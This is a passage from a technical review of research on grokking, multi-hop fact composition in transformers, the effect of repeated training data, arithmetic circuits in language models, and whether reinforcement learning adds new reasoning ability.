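Wang and colleagues explain the effect of the ratio through circuit efficiency, using the number of stored facts as a rough substitute for the size of the weights. A memorising circuit has to store all the single facts and two-step facts in the training set. A generalising circuit stores only the single facts, but needs up to two copies of each. The table applies this count to several training sets.

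| Entities | Ratio | Two-step facts in training | Facts to memorise | Facts in the generalising circuit (at most) | Memorising / generalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5.4 | 205,200 | 245,200 | 80,000 | 3.1 |
| 2,000 | 7.2 | 273,600 | 313,600 | 80,000 | 3.9 |
| 2,000 | 18 | 684,000 | 724,000 | 80,000 | 9.1 |
| 4,000 | 7.2 | 547,200 | 627,200 | 160,000 | 3.9 |

A higher ratio increases the number of facts the memorising circuit has to store, but doesn't change the upper limit for the generalising circuit. Doubling the number of entities doubles both, so neither circuit gains an advantage. This count treats every fact as equally hard to store and ignores the other parts of each circuit, so it can't predict how long grokking will take, but it does predict the direction of both results. Stronger weight decay also made the network generalise sooner, as circuit efficiency would suggest.

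### Why chains need two copies

Wang and colleagues used two methods to find out how a network trained at a ratio of 9 combines facts. The logit lens treats a signal from the middle of the network as if it were the final output, to show which entity the signal most resembles. Causal tracing replaces that signal with one from a run on a different question and checks whether the answer changes.

They found a circuit with two stages. For "Barack, wife, born in", the lower five layers look up Barack's wife, place "Michelle" at the position of the word "wife", and carry "born in" forward unused. The upper three layers then use "Michelle" and "born in" to look up the answer, 1964.

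When the network had just memorised its training data, "Michelle" was already readable in layer 5, but replacing it rarely changed the answer. Its influence on the answer grew during grokking. The network probably went straight from the three words to a stored answer at first, and learned the second lookup late in training.

The circuit also explains the failure with unchained facts. The upper layers can't access what the lower layers have stored, so they need their own copy of any fact used in the second step. Nothing in training leads the network to make that copy for an unchained fact. The network may identify Michelle correctly and still have no birth year for her in the upper layers.

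*How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) tests this explanation more directly by removing certain facts from the second step of all training chains but leaving them elsewhere in the training data. The network then failed on test questions that required those facts in the second step. It learned to answer questions sooner when the relevant fact had appeared there more often in training. A large number of examples therefore doesn't make up for a fact missing from the position where the question requires it.

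### Why comparisons need only one

Wang and colleagues also trained the same kind of transformer to make comparisons. They gave 1,000 entities a value for each of 20 attributes, such as age, and trained the network to identify, for example, which of two entities was younger. At a ratio of 7.2 it again generalised only after a long delay, but this time it could also compare entities using facts about their attributes that had not been used in any training comparison.

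A network can look up two ages at the same time because neither lookup depends on the other. The lower layers retrieve both ages and the upper layers compare them, so a single copy of each fact is enough. The comparison task had half as many single facts as the chain task and the same ratio, so more data can't explain the better result. The better result comes from where the circuit has to store its facts.

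In a harder version, Wang and colleagues withheld some entities' attribute values and provided only a sample of comparisons involving them. The network inferred most of the missing values and scored 99.3% on new comparisons between those entities, where guessing would score about 33%. This shows that a network can infer unstated facts if the training data connects them closely enough. It does not show that a small amount of data would be enough, because the network had 563,000 training facts.

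### Sharing layers between the two lookups

If the upper layers fail because they lack a copy of the facts, letting them use the lower layers' weights should help. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving the last four layers of their transformer the same weights as the first four. At a ratio of 12.6, the network began to combine unchained facts, but much later than it learned to answer the in-distribution questions.

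Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, studied the idea in more detail, with the same numbers of entities, relations and training facts as Wang and colleagues' main run. They applied one block of four layers repeatedly, as the recursive puzzle-solving networks do. With one application, the network failed completely on unchained facts. With two applications, it learned to combine them after about 7,000 passes through the data, and with four applications, after about 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which uses as much computation as two applications of the block, never combined any of them correctly.

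The repeated network first memorised the training set, then generalised to in-distribution questions, and began to combine unchained facts only after reaching near-perfect accuracy on those questions. All the networks had the same training data, so the difference in results came from their design. This is strong evidence against the claim that only more data can produce this kind of generalisation, though it comes from one artificial task.

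Changing how training presents the facts can have a similar effect. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports that a transformer similar to GPT-2 can combine unchained facts, with no change to its design and no extra two-step examples, if training presents single facts in the position they would occupy as the second step of a chain. Presenting only the unchained facts this way was not enough. It worked when training also presented the facts that appeared in chains this way, which connected the unchained facts to the examples from which the network had learned the rule.

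### How the need for data grows with longer chains

The strongest evidence that the amount of data is decisive comes from longer chains of facts. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 transformers on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" Their larger dataset had 500 people and 20 relations. They trained on chains of two, three or four facts and looked for the smallest training set that gave more than 80% accuracy on new questions. "Shortest first" means that training began with two-fact chains and added longer ones in stages.

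| Facts in the chain | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of possible questions | Needed with shortest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 (smallest set tested) | 50% | – |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% | 40,000 |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 12.5% | 100,000 |

Each additional fact in the chain multiplied the number of training questions by ten and halved the share of possible questions they covered. With four-fact chains, accuracy was 6.3% after training on one million questions and 100% after training on two million. A seemingly large training set can therefore produce almost no generalisation if it falls just short of the amount required.

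Yao and colleagues then allowed only one choice for each of the first two relations in the four-fact chains. The chains were as long as before, but 20,000 questions were now enough. The network needs so much data mainly because relations can combine in so many ways, rather than because it has to look up four facts.

The order of the data had a large effect too. Training on shorter questions first cut the number of four-fact questions needed by a factor of twenty, as the last column shows, not counting the shorter questions themselves. When the same shorter questions were mixed in from the beginning, the network still needed two million four-fact questions. Yao and colleagues found that the early stages formed the first lookups and the later stages added to them. The amount of data mattered a great deal in these experiments, but how much the network needed depended on what it had already learned.

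These figures may overstate the minimum, because most runs lasted 20,000 steps and the longest 40,000. The transformer in Wang and colleagues' main run had hardly begun to generalise by 14,000 steps and needed several hundred thousand more. Models trained for much longer might also have generalised from some of Yao and colleagues' smaller training sets.

Kohli and colleagues combined repeated layers with training that moved from short chains to long ones. They used 200 entities and 10 relations, with 15,000 training questions for each chain length. Their network needed over 1.3 million training steps to learn chains of up to four facts, but very few more to learn chains of up to 19. When they took a network that had learned 20-fact chains and trained it only on 21-fact chains, it passed 90% accuracy in as few as 50 more steps.

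This is a small, controlled case of the claim that a model learns quickly once it has the right structure. The number of questions for each chain length stayed the same while the number of possible chains grew tenfold with every added fact, so broad coverage can't explain the result. However, the structure itself formed slowly, and each of the 50 steps used many examples. After training on chains of up to 12 facts, the best versions of the network could handle chains of 19 with more repetitions at test time, but too many repetitions made the answers less reliable.

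Writing out the intermediate steps can also help, since the network can then take the bridge as new input and look up the next fact with the same lower layers. *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* (2025) trained models this way and found that those trained only on two-fact chains still could not answer questions with three. When the training set included three-fact chains at a ratio of 3.6 to single facts, accuracy rose above 90% both in and out of distribution. Written steps therefore removed the difficulty with unchained facts, but the models still needed examples of three-fact chains.

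### Adding synthetic facts to real data

Real collections of facts rarely have ratios like those in these experiments. *Grokking in the Wild* (Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci, 2025) studied 2WikiMultiHopQA, a Wikipedia-based question set with only about 0.5 two-step facts per single fact. At that ratio, a generalising circuit saves little storage. With 38,000 single facts and 19,000 two-step facts, the network would avoid storing 19,000 answers but might need second copies of almost as many single facts.

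Abramov and colleagues used a language model to write additional facts and questions. For comparisons, such as whether two landmarks are in the same country, they went from 120 single facts and 60 questions to 1,000 facts and 8,000 questions, or 8 questions per fact. For chains, they went from 200 facts and 100 questions to 800 facts and 5,000 questions, or 6.25 questions per fact. They trained an eight-layer transformer from random weights for up to about 300,000 steps.

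| Training data | Comparison, in-distribution | Comparison, out-of-distribution | Chains, in-distribution | Chains, out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 59% | – | 3% |
| With synthetic facts | 100% | 96% | 93% | 7% |

The abstract's figure of 95–100% accuracy applies only to the comparisons. The network learned to answer new in-distribution questions about chains, but it still failed almost completely on facts that training had never placed in a chain. This fits the two-circuit explanation and suggests that the failure isn't limited to invented entities. The table's results are also for facts reduced to short triplets. With full Wikipedia paragraphs, training was slower and the out-of-distribution gains were modest.

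The experiment can't separate the effect of the mix of data from that of the amount, because raising the ratio also raised the number of questions, more than 100-fold for comparisons. It is also only partly a test on real data, since most of the final training set was synthetic. Abramov and colleagues report that even false synthetic facts can help, presumably because the network can still learn from them how facts combine. But they acknowledge that training on false facts could distort a model's factual knowledge.

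The ratio real data must reach is uncertain. Abramov and colleagues take 3.6 as the minimum for slow generalisation, while *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) puts the threshold at about 5.4. Both base their figure on experiments by Wang and colleagues, but Wang and colleagues describe a gradual change in speed. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* avoids synthetic facts by selecting a densely connected part of Wikidata, a public database. This raises the ratio by using less of the available data, which would make little sense if only volume mattered.

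### Whether waiting for grokking is worthwhile

A developer who wants a network to combine facts can provide more examples of combinations or train for longer on the existing ones. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared these approaches in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (They are not the group that studied how neurons settle on frequencies.) They used the same numbers of entities and facts as Wang and colleagues, a ratio of 18, and transformers that share weights between layers.

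With the standard training set, the network had learned its training answers by about 100,000 steps. By about 300,000 it reliably found the bridge between two unchained facts, but its final answers became reliable only after about a million. He and colleagues then added training chains that paired each unchained fact in the test with an ordinary one, so that the network saw each unchained fact in both positions, but they never added the test combinations themselves. With these chains, the network solved the test within 300,000 steps. The logit lens showed that it found the bridge the same way as the grokked network, and it was no worse at learning new facts later.

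Well-chosen examples therefore gave at least as good a result as grokking, in less than a third of the time. He and colleagues see long training as a substitute for examples of how facts combine. This weakens the idea that late generalisation produces a special kind of understanding. It also gives data an important role, though the improvement came from adding targeted examples, not simply from using a larger sample.

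Another run added chains that used the unchained facts only in the second position. Test accuracy again rose late, as in grokking, but the correct bridge no longer appeared in the middle layers under the logit lens, so the network was answering in some other way. A late rise in accuracy alone therefore does not show that the expected circuit has formed.

He and colleagues also tested how well a finished circuit handles new facts by fine-tuning the networks on 2,000 new single facts, along with 8,000 old ones and the chains that those old facts supported. If the new fact came first in a chain and an old one second, a network with the two-stage circuit could often answer at once. If the new fact came second, the network found the right bridge but could not complete the answer without either another long period of training or many more examples that used the new facts in chains. The network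 without the expected circuit memorised the new facts but could not combine them with old ones.

This is a problem for the view that a compact circuit, once formed, can be applied to any new material. Sharing layers lets the second lookup use a new fact, but apparently doesn't ensure that it will. Kohli and colleagues' networks also learned to combine unchained facts only in the last stage of training. The experiments by He and colleagues cover only networks with shared layers on one artificial task, so they don't establish how larger pretrained models take in new facts.

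### Repeating examples or showing new ones

All of these networks are trained on the same examples many times, whereas language models are trained on most of their pretraining text only once. Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, tested whether new examples are always better than repeated ones by keeping the total number of examples processed constant and varying how many were distinct.

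One task was to multiply two numbers between 1 and a million modulo 67. The table shows the average accuracy of transformers after 600 million examples.

| Distinct examples | Average repetitions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 60 | 4.4% |
| 25 million | 24 | 40.4% |
| 50 million | 12 | 59.5% |
| 100 million | 6 | 5.4% |
| Unlimited | about 1 | 3.0% |

Results varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. Of the 25 networks trained on 50 million examples, seven learned the task almost perfectly and most of the others got about halfway. None of the 30 networks with unlimited data learned it. When Charton and Kempe extended training to 2 billion examples, the networks they tested with unlimited data still failed, while five of 19 with 100 million distinct examples succeeded.

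Repetition also helped networks find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The score was the number of divisors from 1 to 100 that a network could recognise. After about a billion training examples, networks with 25 million distinct examples recognised 62 on average, and those with unlimited data recognised 27. Too little variety also hurt, as networks with only a million distinct examples learned quickly at first but then overfitted and stopped at 21.

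A mixture of the two worked better still. Charton and Kempe picked 50,000 examples at random and used them for a quarter of the training, with new examples for the rest. After 600 million examples, each of the chosen ones had appeared about 3,000 times, and the networks recognised 67 divisors, compared with 25 when every example was new. Choosing the repeated examples for particular properties instead of at random helped little or not at all, so the gain seems to come from the repetition itself. Charton and Kempe don't know how a network makes use of an example that reappears only once in every 200,000.

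These results are evidence against the assumption that more distinct examples are always better. They don't show that very small training sets work, since the successful ones still had millions of examples. They are also not cases of grokking, because Charton and Kempe saw no delay between fitting the training data and generalising, and the effect did not depend on the training method the way grokking does.

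Charton and Kempe cite evidence from language models that is less favourable to repetition. Hernandez and colleagues (2022) found that repeating part of the training text harmed models with up to 800 million weights. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) trained models of up to nine billion weights on a limited supply of text. They found that up to four passes were about as good as new text, and that further passes became less and less useful. Charton and Kempe argue that such studies can't fully control repetition, because ordinary text already contains copied sentences, paragraphs and whole documents. They suspect that language models benefit from these copies during pretraining, but their own experiments cover only mathematics.

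## Whether the same transition occurs when language models are pretrained

The networks that grokked kept training on examples they had already learned. Language models have little chance to do this during pretraining, because most of the text appears only once or a few times.

There is also no single moment when the model has memorised its training set. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* counts the delay from the point where training accuracy reaches 99%, but no language model reaches that level, because ordinary text isn't predictable enough. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) point out that the loss on a passage can even settle before the model has trained on it.

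A language model also learns many skills at once. Even if each skill had its own late jump, the average loss could still fall smoothly, as in the quantisation model. Researchers therefore have to look at one skill at a time. Grokking would mean that the model does well on its training examples for that skill, still fails on comparable new ones, and learns to get those right much later.

### Dating what a model has learned

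Li and colleagues looked for this pattern in OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion weights. Its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The researchers took ten evenly spaced checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from pretraining and collected 10,000 samples of the pretraining text in each of four areas: mathematics, code, common sense and organic chemistry.

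They counted a sample as memorised from the checkpoint after which its loss stayed below a cut-off and within 0.05 of its final value. To measure generalisation, they lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on benchmark questions. They counted a question as learned from the checkpoint after which the model kept answering it correctly, with at most one later mistake. They then grouped samples and questions by when they were memorised or learned, and matched groups with similar texts.

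In all four matched pairs that Li and colleagues show for mathematics, OLMoE's benchmark accuracy rose well after its loss on the related text had levelled off. The delay was longer for text that the model had memorised later. They call this "local grokking" and accept that the model as a whole did not grok.

The word "memorised" is too strong for what they measured. In their robustness checks, the cut-off was a loss between 1.5 and 2.0, at which a model typically gives the right token a probability of 14 to 22%. A model that had stored the text would give the right token a far higher probability. And if the loss on a passage can settle before the model has trained on it, some of this "memorisation" is generalisation from other text.

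The study also measures the delay between two different tasks. Predicting the next word on a web page about algebra is easier than solving an algebra problem, so the second skill might come later even if the model memorised nothing. In the modulo-7 table, by contrast, the visible and hidden cells are the same kind of problem. The sharp rise in each benchmark group is also partly a result of the sorting, because each group consists of questions that the model began to answer reliably at the same checkpoint. The study shows that benchmark scores can improve after the loss on related text has settled, which is a weaker finding than grokking in the original sense.

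### Shared routes through the experts

Li and colleagues also examined what changes inside OLMoE during the delay. They recorded which experts the router weighted most heavily for each sample at each layer, then counted the edits needed to turn one sample's route into another's. If one text goes through experts 3, 7 and 2 and another through 3, 5 and 2, their routes are one edit apart.

Early in pretraining, nearly all samples took the same route. The routes moved apart as the model learned individual samples, then became more similar again after the loss on those samples had settled. The early layers changed most, while in the last layer the routes kept diverging. Routes for mathematics and code did not steadily converge, so samples seem to come to share routes within a subject. By a second measure, each sample's route also became smoother from one layer to the next.

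We would expect this if the model were starting to process similar texts with a common procedure instead of separate ones. But we can't tell from a shared route what the experts compute, and nobody has identified a generalising circuit in these routes.

Li and colleagues suggest using the measures to monitor generalisation without running benchmarks. The correlation between route distance and benchmark accuracy was between −0.93 and −0.98 in the four areas, while for training loss it ranged from −0.07 to 0.79. These correlations were calculated from at most ten checkpoints, all taken after accuracy had begun its steady rise. Two quantities that both change steadily during training will correlate strongly even if they are unconnected. Li and colleagues also prove that simpler routing is linked to better generalisation, but only for a one-layer model with a fixed router, so the proof doesn't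 explain why routes change.

### Grammar in phrases seen and unseen

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that Li and colleagues have no held-out examples of the same kind as the training data, and that Li and colleagues' fine-tuning makes it unclear how much of the improvement comes from pretraining. Muckatira and colleagues used grammar to build a closer equivalent of the visible and hidden cells.

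Muckatira and colleagues tested the model on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". The model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. For each pair, they took the shortest phrase that contains the contrast ("dogs bark" or "dogs barks") and searched the pretraining text for it. They used pairs with an exact match as training examples and the rest as test examples.

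The researchers trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million weights for 2,000 steps on about 200 million tokens. In the main experiments, which used the 60-million-weight model, accuracy reached 80% on phrases in the training text before it did on other phrases. This held for all five grammatical patterns they analysed, after they dropped a sixth that showed no delay. To check that the delays weren't due to chance, they divided the same pairs at random 1,000 times and found that delays this large were rare.

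That check doesn't rule out word frequency as a simpler explanation. Phrases that occur in the text tend to contain words that are more common, and a model may handle common words earlier even if it has never seen the exact phrase. The check also counted a phrase as seen if it appeared anywhere in the 2,000 steps, possibly after the model had already got the pair right. And 80% on a two-way choice is far below the near-perfect training accuracy that precedes grokking.

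The internal changes also differ from those in modular addition. Muckatira and colleagues measured the difference between the model's internal signals for the correct and incorrect sentences in each pair. After the transition, these differences spread over more independent directions, whereas the weights of a grokked network usually settle into fewer. These findings don't contradict each other, because one is about signals and the other about weights, but the grammar results give no evidence that the model's knowledge became more compact.

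### A table of sums hidden in ordinary text

Natural text is hard to divide into tasks, so Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) added their own tasks in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They pretrained OLMo-style models with 4 million to 4 billion weights on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, and inserted short examples of a task that the text was very unlikely to contain.

They picked 100 words at random and assigned each a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these words are followed by one of two labels, which shows whether the first word's number is smaller than the second's. For example, in "address analyze pony", the label "pony" means "true". In the addition task, the third word is the one whose number is the sum of the first two words' numbers modulo 100. The models trained on half of the 10,000 possible pairs in each task and were tested on the other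 half.

Huang and colleagues varied how often the examples appeared, from about 1,000 in each batch of training text to one in every ten batches. The table lists the resulting totals for a full run of 50,000 batches.

| Examples of the task | Total in a full run | Average appearances of each training pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 per batch | 50 million | 10,000 |
| 100 per batch | 5 million | 1,000 |
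| 10 per batch | 500,000 | 100 |
| 1 per batch | 50,000 | 10 |
| 1 per ten batches | 5,000 | 1 |

Larger models learned both tasks at lower frequencies than smaller ones, and they also answered new pairs correctly. In modular addition, some models first memorised the training pairs and generalised later, so grokking can occur during language pretraining. But it occurred only in larger models and only at higher frequencies, where each pair came up many times. Huang and colleagues had in effect run a standard grokking experiment inside a language model's training, and they suggest that similar learning may happen naturally, "especially for rarely observed tasks". The addition results don't support the claim about rare tasks, since the rarer versions of the task did not produce grokking.

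The models that generalised had also formed structures like those in small networks. On the addition task, Huang and colleagues found more of the circular patterns that Nanda and colleagues had identified, in larger models and at higher frequencies. The evidence is stronger for the comparison task, because they tested whether the structure affects the answer. A model had arranged the 100 words in order along a single direction in its internal signals. When they replaced a word's position on that line with another word's, the answer changed as expected 96% of the time.

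### Why small models lose rare tasks

Huang and colleagues argue that a small model learns something from each rare example, but that training on other data overwrites what it learned before the next such example appears. A small model that lacks the circuit may therefore still be large enough to hold it.

They worked this out in a simplified setting with 32 regression tasks, in which a network of width N has room for N features. The value of a feature for reducing the loss is

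utility = frequency of the task × importance of the feature within the task

and the best network keeps the N features with the highest utility. Suppose that a common task makes up 95% of the examples and a rare one 5%, and that the features of each have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, 1/25 and so on. The common task's features then have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038, while the rare task's best feature has 0.05. A network with room for four features spends them all on the common task. A fifth place goes to the rare one.

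The same setting shows how the overwriting happens. Imagine a single neuron that can point towards either task. After one rare example has turned it slightly towards the rare task, each common example turns it back. After G common examples, the remaining share of the turn is about

(1 − 2η)^G

where η is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01, 82% remains after ten common examples and only 13% after a hundred. In a wider network, other neurons can take care of the common task. Once they have learned it well, the common examples hardly change the weights any more, so what the network learned from a rare example survives until the next one.

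Huang and colleagues tested this in language models by keeping the total number of comparison examples the same but changing their spacing. Some models saw one example in every batch, while others saw 100 together in every hundredth batch. Wider gaps led to a higher loss on the task, which would be hard to explain if only the total mattered.

They also measured how closely the direction in which ordinary text pushed the weights aligned with the direction that matters for the comparison task, among the neurons most involved in it. On a scale from 0 (no alignment) to 1 (perfect alignment), the average was 0.10 in the model with 20 million weights, though it varied widely from batch to batch. In the model with a billion weights, it was almost exactly 0. Part of this difference arises because two random directions are less likely to line up when there are more dimensions. That fits the explanation,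 because a wider model has more dimensions.

Charton and Kempe's small transformers could benefit from a training example that recurred only once in every 200,000. But the examples in between came from the same task, so there was no reason for them to undo what the networks had learned about it.

### How often, or how much in total

Scaling laws suggest that more text cannot fully replace a larger model. The formula that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted includes one term for the amount of data and one for the number of weights, and unlimited text removes only the data term. For Chinchilla, the two terms add up to about 0.157. For a model with fewer than about 11 billion weights, the weights term alone is larger than that, so by this formula the model could never match Chinchilla's loss, however much text it trained on. Huang and colleagues make the same argument in general form, but they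 caution that the power law may not hold when extrapolated that far.

Results from their simplified networks are consistent with this. The small networks still did not learn the rare tasks when trained for ten times as long, with ten times as many rare examples. For a small network, then, a task's share of training can matter more than its total number of examples.

The evidence from the language models is less clear, because raising a task's frequency in a run of fixed length also raises the total number of task examples the model sees. At 10 to 100 examples per batch, models of all sizes had about the same loss on the inserted task once they had reached the same loss on ordinary text. Larger models reached that point with less data. At one example per batch, the smaller models fell behind one after another, and their loss on the task levelled off. They might have improved with much longer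 training, which Huang and colleagues did not test.

Huang and colleagues conclude that including a skill more often in the training data may be more efficient than training a larger model. This supports the idea that the mix of data can make up for a model's small size, and it would suit Karpathy's plan to train a small core on filtered text. But giving one skill a larger share of the data leaves less for the others, and the developer still has to know which skills to include.

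### Addition in language models

The inserted tasks show that pretraining can produce a compact circuit when researchers arrange the data for it. Ordinary addition is a better test of whether language models form such circuits from natural text. Correct answers alone don't show that a model has formed one, because there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and a web-sized corpus may contain a large share of them for the model to memorise.

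Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked inside three models with 6 to 8 billion weights. GPT-J answered 80.5% of the addition problems correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1-8B 98.0%. All three represented a number as a point on a helix, a shape like a spiral staircase. The point's height shows roughly how large the number is, and its position around the circle shows where the number falls in a repeating cycle. The models used four cycles at once, repeating every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers.

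For 36 + 59, the circle that repeats every 10 numbers has 36 at six tenths of a turn and 59 at nine tenths. Adding these gives one and a half turns, which is the position of every number ending in 5. On the circle that repeats every 100 numbers, the same addition gives 95. This is the rotation procedure from modular addition, adapted to decimal numbers. Because 5 and 105 have the same position on each circle, only their height distinguishes them.

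In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the calculation through the layers:

1. The model represents each number as a helix at that number's position in the text.
2. Attention, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies both helices to the last position.
3. Layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for the sum.
4. Layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into logits for the answer.

They tested the helix by replacing GPT-J's signal for a number with one calculated from the formula. In the most affected layer, inserting the real signal for 36 into a different sum raised the logit of the original answer by 8.34 on average. The calculated helix raised it by 7.21, and a smooth curve without circles raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. Removing the helix from the signal did about as much damage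 as removing the whole signal.

The helix is a compact representation, needing only nine values per number. The circuit that uses it is larger but still a small part of the model. With 1% of its neurons active and the others held at their average, GPT-J still completed 80% of the sums it was tested on. The helix explained the signals less well for other tasks, such as dividing by 5 or multiplying by 1.5, so the models probably use additional structure for those.

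The evidence is weakest for the third step, because Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how GPT-J combines the two helices. They call the procedure the clock, but a network that averages positions, like the pizza networks, could produce the same result. Nikankin and colleagues (2024) studied the same three models and concluded that they rely on many rules of thumb stored in individual neurons instead of one algorithm. The two accounts may describe the same neurons at different levels. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 looks like a rule of thumb on its own, but it can also be one of many neurons that read the ten-number circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the clock may be one of several methods the models use, especially in Llama, where the helix for the sum had less influence on the answer.

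Anthropic's 2025 tracing of addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku supports the idea that several methods work together. One path estimates the size of the answer, while lookup-like paths find its last digit. For 36 + 59, an answer in the nineties that ends in 5 must be 95. The lookup needs only 100 pairs of last digits to cover every pair of whole numbers, so it is much smaller than a table of sums. A circuit can therefore generalise even though part of it is memorised, and the line between memorising and generalising circuits is less sharp than in a network trained on a single table.

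A model may also use its addition circuit for other problems. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama reasons about cyclic concepts with base-10 addition. If so, Llama wouldn't need a separate circuit for each kind of cycle, unlike a small network that learns each modulus from scratch.

Researchers found these circuits in finished models, so we don't know whether they formed late, after the models had memorised some sums. Pythia's developers published checkpoints from throughout its pretraining, which could be used to find out. If models learn addition through something like grokking, they should first get sums that are common in the training text right, and get rare ones right only once the helix for the sum has formed.

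## Whether a few examples teach new reasoning or bring out existing ability

When a little extra training raises a model's score, the model may have learned something new or begun to use an ability it already had. Researchers check which by letting the model attempt each problem many times before the extra training, replacing the rewards with meaningless ones, looking for the test problems in the pretraining data, and testing the trained model on problems harder than any it could solve before.

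### Many attempts at each problem

The usual measure for the first check is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a fraction p of its attempts at a problem succeed, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has only two problems, and the model's success rates on them change as follows.

| | Problem A | Problem B | pass@1 | pass@128 |
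|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far better on a single attempt. But the untrained model could already solve both problems occasionally, and the trained model can no longer solve one of them.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts per problem on Minerva, a mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained version. In another run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to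 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

A model can also reach the right answer by luck, which becomes more likely with more attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On an easier test, GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were five of six and four of six. The results were similar in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

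The trained model falls behind at high k partly because its output is less varied, and a model that always tries the same approach gains little from extra attempts. When Yue and colleagues made its output as varied as the base model's, it improved slightly but still fell behind. They leave open whether much longer reinforcement learning would let it overtake the base model.

Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions gave a different result from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on solutions by R1, and this version solved clearly more problems than the original at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that a teacher can give a model new ways of reasoning. LIMO and s1 also used teachers' solutions, so the results for reinforcement learning don't establish that those small sets only brought out existing ability. But DeepSeek used 800,000 samples, a thousand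 times as many as LIMO, so its model doesn't show that 800 examples can extend what a model can solve.

### Rewards that ignore the answer

If a model improves when its rewards are unrelated to the right answers, the rewards can't have taught it mathematics. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its MATH500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. In the first version of the paper, they also reported gains of 24.1 points from rewarding wrong answers and 13.8 points from rewarding only the format. The same kinds of reward often failed to improve the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

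Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a rule that limits how far each update can change the model. Training compares each token's new probability with its old one and stops rewarding or penalising the token once the ratio has moved too far in that direction. With a limit of 20%, a token that had a probability of 0.5 can move freely between 0.4 and 0.6. Random rewards push it up as often as down within that range. Above 0.6 only the downward pushes still count, and below 0.4 only the upward ones, so the remaining pushes move it back equally from both sides.

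A token with a probability of 0.85 has limits of 0.68 and 1.02. Its probability can't exceed 1, so it never reaches the upper limit, but it can fall below the lower one and get pushed back up. Over many updates, the model becomes more likely to do whatever it already did most often. Qwen2.5-Math often writes its reasoning as code, without running it. With spurious rewards, the share of answers that used code rose from 65% to over 90%, and Shao and colleagues think reasoning in code helps the model.

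Researchers disagree about this explanation. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes two rival explanations. One is that the model recalls test problems it saw in pretraining. The other is that random rewards help any model that is already strong at the task, because the bias from clipping is too small to matter. The studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models, and the review describes the question as open. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that clipping under random rewards makes a model more confident, but that this alone does not improve its answers.

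The starting score is another source of disagreement. *Exploration vs Exploitation* notes that Qwen-Math is very sensitive to prompt format, so a study that uses an unsuitable prompt starts from an artificially low score. Some of the improvement may then come from learning to handle the prompt, much as some of the gain from training on the sail problem came from learning to finish an answer properly.

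### Test problems in the pretraining data

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for memorised test problems by showing models only the beginning of each one. One MATH500 problem starts "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", and the rest asks whether 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest exactly and gave the correct answer, 7. The opening words don't hint at 2²⁴, so the model must have seen the problem before.

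The table shows how often the models reproduced the rest of a problem word for word from its first 60%.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

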